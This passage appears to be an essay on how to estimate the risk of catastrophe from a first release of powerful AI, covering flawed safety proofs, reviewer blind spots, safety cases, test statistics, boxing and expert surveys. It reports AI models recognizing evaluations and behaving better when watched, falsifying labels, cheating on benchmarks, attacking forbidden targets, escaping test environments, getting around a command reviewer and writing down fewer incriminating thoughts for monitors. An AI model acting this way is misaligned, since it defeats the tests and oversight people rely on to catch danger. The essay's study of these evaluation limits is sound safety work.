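If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that all three are unsound is 1 in 1,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%, and adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption can't bring it lower.

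Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The paper objects that such a small estimate isn't robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is much greater than the chance of disaster it gives. Suppose, very generously, that the argument has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being unsound, and that disaster would have a one-in-a-trillion chance if it were. Together these give a 10⁻²⁴ chance of disaster, ten quadrillion times Mangano's figure.

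That is still a tiny risk, because the failure of a collider's safety argument gives no particular reason to expect a disaster, since more energetic collisions have occurred in nature many times. Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought the chance of disaster given a flaw was too uncertain to dismiss when every human life was at stake. Karnofsky's AI has no comparable natural record. If its safety argument fails, people face an agent far more capable than they are, with goals that nobody has verified.

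### Failed proofs in cryptography

A formal proof ought to be more reliable than a physicist's estimate. But *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces a comment in which Wei Dai feared that a proof of an AI's safety might be wrong or might use a wrong definition of safety, both of which have happened in cryptography.

In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of scrambling a message before encrypting it. Cryptographers widely believed that the accompanying proof covered attackers who can get other messages decrypted. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that it did not, and that no proof of the same general kind could. Other cryptographers then proved that OAEP was secure when combined with RSA, the cipher people actually used with it, so the flaw in the original argument did no serious harm.

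OCB2 is a method for encrypting messages and detecting forgeries. Rogaway, a leading expert, published it in 2004 in a short paper with a proof of its security, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a mistake in the proof that had gone unnoticed for 14 years, and used it to forge messages. Other researchers soon extended the attack to decrypt messages.

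Wi-Fi security failed even though its proof was correct. In 2005 researchers proved that the procedure by which a device and a router agree on a key keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to trick a device into installing the same key again, which let an attacker decrypt its traffic. The theorem still held because the attacker never learned the key, but it didn't require devices to install each key only once. An AI's builders could make the same mistake by proving that the AI will never harm people according to a definition of harm that leaves something out.

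These cases are famous because they went wrong, and many other security proofs have held up. The flaws came to light because other people kept attacking the systems for years after release, and companies could then release fixes. Wei Dai expected proving an AI safe to be much harder than proving an encryption scheme secure, and the builders would not have decades to improve their methods.

### What 100 reviewers add

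Suppose a safety argument contains a fatal flaw and each of 100 reviewers has a 5% chance of spotting it. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so even weak reviewers are very likely to catch the flaw as a group.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that they share a blind spot, such as a mistaken theory that they all learned as students, and that none of them can see the flaw if they do. The chance that everyone misses it is then

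0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 30%

This is about fifty times as high, and hiring another 900 reviewers would barely change it. Shared blind spots can last a long time. For more than 30 years, biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46. The people making each new count probably knew which answer to expect, so their counts were weaker checks on the earlier ones than they seemed.

The chance that an argument is flawed despite a clean review also depends on how likely a flaw was before the review. The table assumes that reviewers always approve a sound argument.

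| Chance of a flaw before review | After 100 independent reviewers find nothing | After 100 reviewers with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 95% | 10% | 85% |
| 99% | 37% | 97% |

Karnofsky's figure roughly requires being 95% sure of a flaw after the review. Someone who trusts the reviewers' independence would have to start out 99.97% sure to end up there, while someone who allows for the possible blind spot could start at about 98%. Someone could also reach Karnofsky's figure by thinking the reviewers have almost no chance of understanding the problem. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the flaw, all 100 miss it 90% of the time, so their approval is very weak evidence that there is no flaw.

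The builders can weaken the evidence from expert review without meaning to. If they repair the argument after every objection and send it back to the same reviewers, the reviewers will eventually stop objecting. Many flaws will be gone by then, but any that remain are ones these reviewers can't see. A new group of reviewers would be a better check, especially if they came from a different field.

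Ord and colleagues recommend having separate people redo the calculations and looking for other theories that lead to the same answer. They would also have a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" assesses it objectively, with each team criticizing the other. Having a hundred people look for mistakes in the same document is a much weaker check than having each of them try to solve the problem from scratch.

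### Safety cases

In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, engineers present arguments of this kind as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. Unlike a general assurance, a safety case lets a critic see which claims support which and challenge the weakest.

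A safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked carefully for the dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but in 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. People at the contractor, the independent adviser and the customer had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

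Doubts about individual claims also add up. If a safety case needs 20 independent claims to be true, someone who is 99% sure of each should be only about 82% sure that all of them are true.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to state such confidence for an argument that an AI cannot give much help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to reach defensible numbers, although trying could improve the case by exposing weak points. They also proposed having several language models estimate the confidence in each basic claim, read one another's reasons, and estimate again. This makes the process easier to repeat, but models trained on much the same text may agree because they share a mistake.

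The easiest safety case to support is that the AI is unable to do harm, because developers can measure what a weak system fails to do. Nobody could make that case for Karnofsky's AI, which is powerful enough to reshape the world. Its developers would have to show that it has no goal of doing harm, or that it wouldn't do harm under any conditions it will meet.

### What can mathematics guarantee?

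Some researchers want to replace most of this judgment with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

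Max Tegmark defends a version of this in *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes a specification of what a program should do, and an AI writes the program together with a proof that it meets the specification. Both may be too long for anyone to read, but a small, simple program can check the proof. People then need to trust only the checker and the specification, not the AI that wrote the proof.

A proof checker could nearly eliminate errors of calculation, including the kind that broke OCB2. It wouldn't do the same for errors in the world model or specification, such as the kind that broke Wi-Fi. Suppose the world model, the specification and the proof each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A perfect proof checker lowers this only to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to cover a range of possibilities,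 all of which the proof must hold for. A wider range is more likely to include the truth, but it also makes the proof harder.

Even the mathematical part may have limits. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI. This resembles Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Programmers can still prove that particular programs stop, and an AI's builders need a proof only for their own AI, which they could design to be easier to verify. But the design that is easiest to verify may well be less capable than the one they wanted. Gumbau Mezquita also considers whether a certified property survives when the system modifies itself. If it doesn't, a proof about the AI as released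 could soon be out of date.

Engineers rarely use formal proof even for ordinary software. A supporter of provably safe AI, replying to the post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepted this as some evidence of serious obstacles. He also agreed with most of the post's specific criticisms, but he expected more powerful adversaries to increase the need for proofs, and AIs that are better at mathematics to make proofs easier to produce.

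In a footnote to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky angrily denies that he wanted a proof of this kind. People often assume he did because MIRI used to publish mathematical papers. He writes that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle, and that MIRI knew this from the start. In the main text he adds that aerospace engineers never claim mathematical guarantees for a space probe, since test conditions never quite match those of the flight.

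One commenter thought the misunderstanding was reasonable and quoted MIRI's website from 2021. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't written the passage and that it was the wrong way to put the idea. Another commenter defended the papers by comparing them to the mathematics behind the moon landing, where proofs helped engineers understand parts of the problem, though nobody could have proved that the rocket would arrive.

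One commenter agreed that mathematics alone can't prove an AI safe, because safety depends on facts about the physical world. But the commenter argued that people can prove an AI safe under certain assumptions and then test those assumptions, much as cryptographers do. On this view, at least a critical core of the AI's code should correspond exactly to the mathematics. The commenter also thought that experiments need such a mathematical theory, because without one experimenters will probably draw the wrong general lessons from their results.

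A commenter in the discussion of *Why Theorems?* objected that people can calculate guarantees from their assumptions and "reality will still do something unexpected", and therefore preferred to develop AI in small steps with feedback. Yudkowsky and the commenter agree more than the footnote suggests, since both take any guarantee to be conditional. But the commenter's plan depends on experiments, and Karnofsky's builders have done none. If a proof is flawless, the formula's chance that the argument is sound equals the chance that its assumptions are true. If there is a 30% chance that they are false, and half of such failures would be fatal, the probability of catastrophe is 15%, and more work on the proof won't lower it.

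## How much would boxing and component tests change the estimate?

In Karnofsky's scenario, the builders can only check their assumptions by thinking about them. Builders who can run tests might find that an assumption is false. Beckstead thought a 90% chance of catastrophe was too high for a project with component tests and boxing. How much a forecaster should lower the estimate depends mainly on how often a dangerous AI would pass the same tests.

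### What a passed test is worth

Call an AI dangerous if releasing it would lead to catastrophe, and write D for "this AI is dangerous". Bayes' rule gives the probability of D after the AI passes a test:

P(D | pass) = P(pass | D) × P(D) / [P(pass | D) × P(D) + P(pass | not D) × P(not D)]

Suppose the builders start with a 50% credence that their AI is dangerous (D), and the test passes 20% of dangerous AIs and 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 AIs like theirs, 500 would be dangerous, and 100 of those would pass, along with 475 of the 500 safe ones. An AI that passes would therefore have a 100/575, or about 17%, chance of being dangerous.

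Now suppose that dangerous AIs pass 90% of the time because they behave well when people are watching. Then 450 dangerous AIs and 475 safe ones pass, and the chance of danger after a pass is still about 49%. The builders see the same result in both cases, so they can't tell from a pass which kind of test they have.

The table shows the effect on other starting estimates. Safe AIs pass 95% of the time in every column.

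| Estimate before testing | After one test that dangerous AIs pass 20% of the time | After two independent tests of that kind | After one test that dangerous AIs pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 29% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 17% | 4% | 49% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Someone who starts from Karnofsky's 90% and has only the poorer kind of test would need to see the AI pass 41 independent tests to lower the estimate to 50%. The results wouldn't be independent if the AI recognized every test by the same clues.

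Failed tests are also useful, because builders can scrap the AIs that fail. With the better test, 400 of the 425 AIs that fail are dangerous, so scrapping them all would reduce the number of dangerous AIs released from 500 to 100. But retraining a failed AI and testing it again may only give it more chances to pass. If retraining fixed nothing and each attempt had an independent 20% chance of passing, 67% of dangerous AIs would pass within five attempts.

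### Testing inside a box

In 2012 a participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's scenario suggested a trial run with a hidden failsafe that would destroy the AI if anyone let it out. The same person also suggested running the AI with its decision-making and goal-setting switched off. Switching these off might make the trial safer, but the builders would then be testing a different system from the one they planned to release.

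Even a leaky box can be worth using. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is dangerous, and a dangerous AI has a 10% chance of escaping during the test, with the same result as a release. If the builders release the AI only after a pass, and dangerous AIs that stay in the box pass 20% of the time, the total chance of catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 14%

This is much better than the 50% chance from releasing the AI untested. But if dangerous AIs pass 90% of the time, the total is 45.5%, and the builders have gained very little. Builders who would otherwise have left the AI switched off are worse off in both cases, because they have taken on a risk they could have avoided.

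In several evaluations in 2026, AI agents reached real systems outside the test environment, so builders can't assume that a test will stay contained. Evaluators often switch off a product's safeguards to see how the underlying model behaves, which can leave a test less protected than ordinary use. After one such incident, OpenAI tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the most capable model it had broadly released, describes stricter isolation and a monitoring system that alerts people who can stop a run. These measures reduce the chance of an escape, but they rely on people being able to stop the AI after an alert.

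### How many clean trials are enough?

A good box lets builders repeat a test many times. If each trial independently has the same chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 1%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

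The limit applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AIs for deception, had GPT-6 Astra label data in a simulated research task. According to OpenAI, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. For such runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the failure rate. But in 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is more than eleven times that limit.

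Very low failure rates are hard to establish even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone with no other information should conclude when a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Like Laplace's rule, their answer starts from ignorance:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. A frequently quoted requirement for airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Engineers would have to watch a program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to get even odds that it will run for another billion. If they tested it for much less time, nearly all their confidence would have to come from what they believed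 before the test.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need more failure-free running before they can trust the repaired program.

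The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If engineers test a single copy, the expected wait for the first failure is over a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is still 114 years. The wait can be much shorter for a system that acts rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If the system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days.

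Builders need such long tests to show that a release is safe, but not to decide whether the risk from an AI is closer to 90% or 30%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a catastrophe, each as dangerous as a release and each giving the AI a real opportunity to cause one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had set any fixed limit on what engineers can show. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but engineers who rely on such tests have to worry more about whether they can trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the method for deciding whether each result is correct.

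### When the AI recognizes the test

Trials also stop resembling real use if the AI can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment in which they added or removed thoughts about tests in AIs' written reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), this changed how often the AIs took covert actions.

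In Apollo's later tests, Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. In terms of Bayes' rule, Apollo couldn't say that a dangerous AI would have misbehaved much more often.

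Counting how often an AI mentions that it is being tested can miss much of its awareness of tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two versions of Anthropic's AI, Claude. When asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have thought test awareness was falling.

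Recognizing a test matters for the estimate only if it changes what the AI does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that this was a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

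These results are tentative, since peralice spent only a couple of days on them and chose the line most likely to reveal an effect. But suppose they are right, and an evaluator runs Fable 5.2 on this task 20 times. Without the line, the AI cheats about a third of the time, so the chance of seeing no cheating would be 0.66²⁰, or about 0.02%. With the line, the chance would be 0.93²⁰, or about 23%.

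The same post gives an example of the oracle problem. Fable 5.2 had cheated so rarely across the wider benchmark that peralice first took some of the remaining cases for mistakes by the automatic grader. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the AI had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

Evaluation awareness can also make an AI look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behavior in similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. The models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8%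 when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the material. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Anthropic judged that awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8, and Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments on other models that also found small effects. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little indication of how the model's behavior had changed, or in which direction. Without that information, a forecaster can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

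An AI can wrongly believe that it is in a test. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked forbidden targets only because it had correctly recognized them as simulated, the attacks would be weaker evidence of danger in the real world. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their permitted targets.

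### Forecasting rare failures

Building tests from real work can make them harder to recognize. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and removed the last turn from each conversation. Astra then produced a new last turn while another AI simulated the software tools' responses. A third AI tried to pick the real record from each pair and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

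OpenAI used an automatic monitor to rate misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, in 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

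By the rule of three, finding no level-4 flags in 54,218 tasks implies a rate below about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a million tasks would still contain about 55 such cases. The limit also assumes that the monitor would have flagged any level-4 case. The monitor judged misbehavior from Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI has a plan it would hide until a rare opportunity, though it is good evidence about which model misbehaves more often in everyday coding.

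Developers can also try to extrapolate from common failures to rarer ones. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet an aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation can forecast failure rates too low to test in practice, but nobody could check whether the trend still held at those rates.

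### Testing the parts separately

If the whole AI is too dangerous to test, or too good at recognizing tests, the builders could test pieces that are too simple to be either. A participant in the 2012 discussion described how this might work:

1. Divide the program into small modules, and specify which inputs each one may receive and which outputs it may produce.
2. Try to make each module produce a forbidden output. If one does, redesign it and start its tests again, or narrow its permitted inputs and redesign the modules that feed it.
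3. When two connected modules both pass, join them and test the pair as a single module.
4. Meanwhile, use mathematics to look for sequences of permitted outputs that could together lead to a bad result.

After years of work, the builders would have a system that met its specifications under all conceivable conditions, although nobody had ever run the whole system. Another participant pointed out that it is conceptually difficult to get from "these pieces are individually certified" to "the system as a whole is certified".

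Components that each behave correctly can still be dangerous when combined. A module that predicts the results of actions is harmless by itself, and so is one that carries out a fixed list of instructions. Combined and given a goal, they can pursue it in ways that neither could alone. The plan in the 2012 discussion therefore depends on every dangerous behavior first appearing in a harmless form in some smaller combination. One participant imagined an automated warehouse in which a camera triggered a gun turret to fire on a delivery driver, because the AI's goal was to keep goods in the warehouse. Testing the camera and turret together would reveal the problem, but only if the builders thought to try it. Ten modules can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and thirty can form over a billion.

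Littlewood and Strigini found a similar weakness in calculations that derive a system's reliability from that of its parts. Engineers usually take their model of how the parts interact from the design, so the model leaves out interactions that the designers didn't foresee. Adding backup parts helps less than it seems to, because different versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, even when teams write them independently.

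### Does a neural network have parts?

The 2012 plan assumes that someone can state what each module should do. A neural network has parts, such as layers, but its developers have no specification of what each part should accept or produce, so testers have no list of forbidden outputs to look for. Interpretability researchers might be able to supply that specification by working out what the parts do.

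Donnelly and colleagues tested several interpretability tools on a seemingly simple task. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available language model, on 164,470 fictional documents about AIs that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to keep using the sign but stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign showed the researchers when the model had recognized a test, and they used the tools to try to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared.

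None of the tools did this reliably. The researchers tried ten linear probes, which look for a fixed pattern in the activity, 22 measures that translate the activity into words, and a copy of the original model that could answer questions about another model's activity. They considered this an easy setting because the model under study relied on conspicuous clues. The network may still have a part that recognizes tests, in a form that these tools can't read, but builders can't certify that part without finding it.

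Human names for an AI's abilities may also not match how its network is organized. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Consistent with this, the model trained by Donnelly and colleagues put the sign on nearly every question from a standard general-knowledge exam but on only 5% of the requests in one collection of harmful prompts, though both were tests.

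However, some evidence suggests that a network may be partly separable. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then reduced this behavior by pushing its internal activity toward the pattern for real use. If researchers can adjust one tendency without disturbing the rest, that could help builders make repairs, but it wouldn't let them take out a module and test it under every permitted input.

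The software around a network does have parts in the ordinary sense. For example, OpenAI uses a second AI to review certain commands before Codex can run them. In tests that began just after the reviewer had blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited gaps in how the review system was set up, so the combined system could fail even though the reviewer had made the right decision.

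### What carries over from weaker models

Builders can also test a complete AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe and apply what they learn to its successor. Carlsmith had this kind of low-stakes practice in mind. Littlewood and Strigini write that engineers have more confidence in a new design if it is simple and changes as little as possible from a trusted one. They add that the record of earlier products may be too short, and that the new product may differ from them in some important way. They knew of no convincing way to measure how similar one software product is to another.

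AI developers already rely on such comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model shows no new worrying alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This inference is easier than the one needed at a first critical try, when the new model would be more capable than the one already assessed.

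Some training carries over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI tested models on a set of very hard hacking problems and placed a second target in the surrounding software. Attacking that target would be cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI had penalized cheating in other tasks but had not trained Astra on this kind of trap, so the result is evidence that Astra's training generalized.

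AISI tested a similar temptation in simulated challenges. When the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra's perfect record on OpenAI's trap had not predicted its behavior in AISI's challenges, even if Astra suspected that they were simulated.

Findings about one model version can also fail to hold for the next. By peralice's account, Fable 5.2 was the first model to cheat less when told about a test, and it appeared four days after a post reporting that models often keep cheating even when the test is obvious. Carlsmith thinks it is particularly important whether AIs will actively work against people's attempts to learn about their motives. If only sufficiently capable AIs do this, tests on weaker models will look more reassuring than they should.

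A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the chance that a result carries over. Suppose a weaker AI passes the better test from the start of this section, which would lower a 50% estimate to 17% if the result applied to its successor. If the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that it applies, and would otherwise stay at 50%, the new estimate is 0.7 × 17% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 27%. If they think the chance is only 30%, the new estimate is about 40%.

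## Why do experts' estimates differ so widely?

Two forecasters who see the same test results can reach estimates of 27% and 40% because they disagree about whether the results apply to a stronger AI. Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI are much further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Karnofsky at 50% and Yudkowsky above 95%. In 2012, however, Karnofsky gave a figure above 90% and Yudkowsky objected to it. Some of these gaps are real disagreements about AI, but others arise because people answered different questions.

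### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and published its latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, before the security incidents of 2026.

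AI Impacts asked researchers how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 10%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this spread in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything.

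The median rose from 5% to 10% in a year, but opinion probably moved less than this suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. In the later survey, 51% did when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

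The wording of the question also affects the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, each researcher saw one of three versions, chosen at random. One was the general question, one added a deadline of 100 years, and one asked about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 the median was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two, even though losing control of AI is only one way for it to cause a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than AI catastrophe overall. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

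For another question in the 2023 survey, researchers divided 100% probability among five possible effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a mean of 9% for "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction, compared with 16.2% for the general question. The median was 5% for both.

In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect of wording. They gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once. Someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would also have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair defense of the median, but the experiment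 is still a reason not to treat any one answer as precise.

Opinion may have shifted since December 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Only 34% of AI Impacts' respondents had preferred slower progress. But the questions and respondents differed, and wanting to slow down doesn't show how likely someone thinks catastrophe is, since even a 2% risk might lead them to want a pause.

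Neither these surveys nor the forecasting studies described below asked about a one-shot release without prior testing, so their figures can't be read as estimates for one. A researcher who thinks such a release has only a 5% chance of happening could give it a 1% or a 99% chance of ending in catastrophe and still put the overall probability of catastrophe at 10%.

### Superforecasters and specialists

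In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether debate brings estimates closer together. For months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on questions about the near future) argued online, and FRI paid prizes for persuasive explanations. The median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as near 3%, which omits the superforecasters' lower figure.

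FRI then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The "concerned" participants, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups spent many hours reading and debating, but neither moved much toward the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement doesn't come from a lack of information or of exposure to the opposing arguments, because if it did, the exercise would have changed more minds.

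The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning the answer would close the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. So different forecasts for the next few years explain little of the disagreement.

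Both the skeptics and the concerned group gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Their estimates were also much closer when the question covered more outcomes and the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Many of the skeptics therefore expected that any disaster would come slowly or leave people alive.

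The remaining disagreement was largely about priors. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived so far, so they wanted very strong evidence before predicting its end. The concerned group thought that creating something smarter than people was dangerous unless shown otherwise, and that anyone who called it safe should have to show why. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Few tests or incidents are that informative, which may be why the debate changed estimates so little.

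Superforecasters have good records, but mostly on questions about politics and economics. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached it in July 2025. This counts slightly in favor of the experts, but someone can underestimate an AI's mathematical ability and still be right about whether it will kill people.

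### Different events, deadlines and conditions

Experts' estimates may differ partly because they cover different outcomes. In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance that AI would take over, a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly ruined its future within those ten years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46%, next to people who may have been thinking only of extinction. His estimate for extinction alone would have been less than half as large.

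Public statements from September 2026 differ in the same way. The quotations in the table come from Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

| Person | Estimate of human extinction | Deadline | Condition |
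|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | Over 10% | Next decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Next decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | None, but mostly because of actions in the next ten years or less | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

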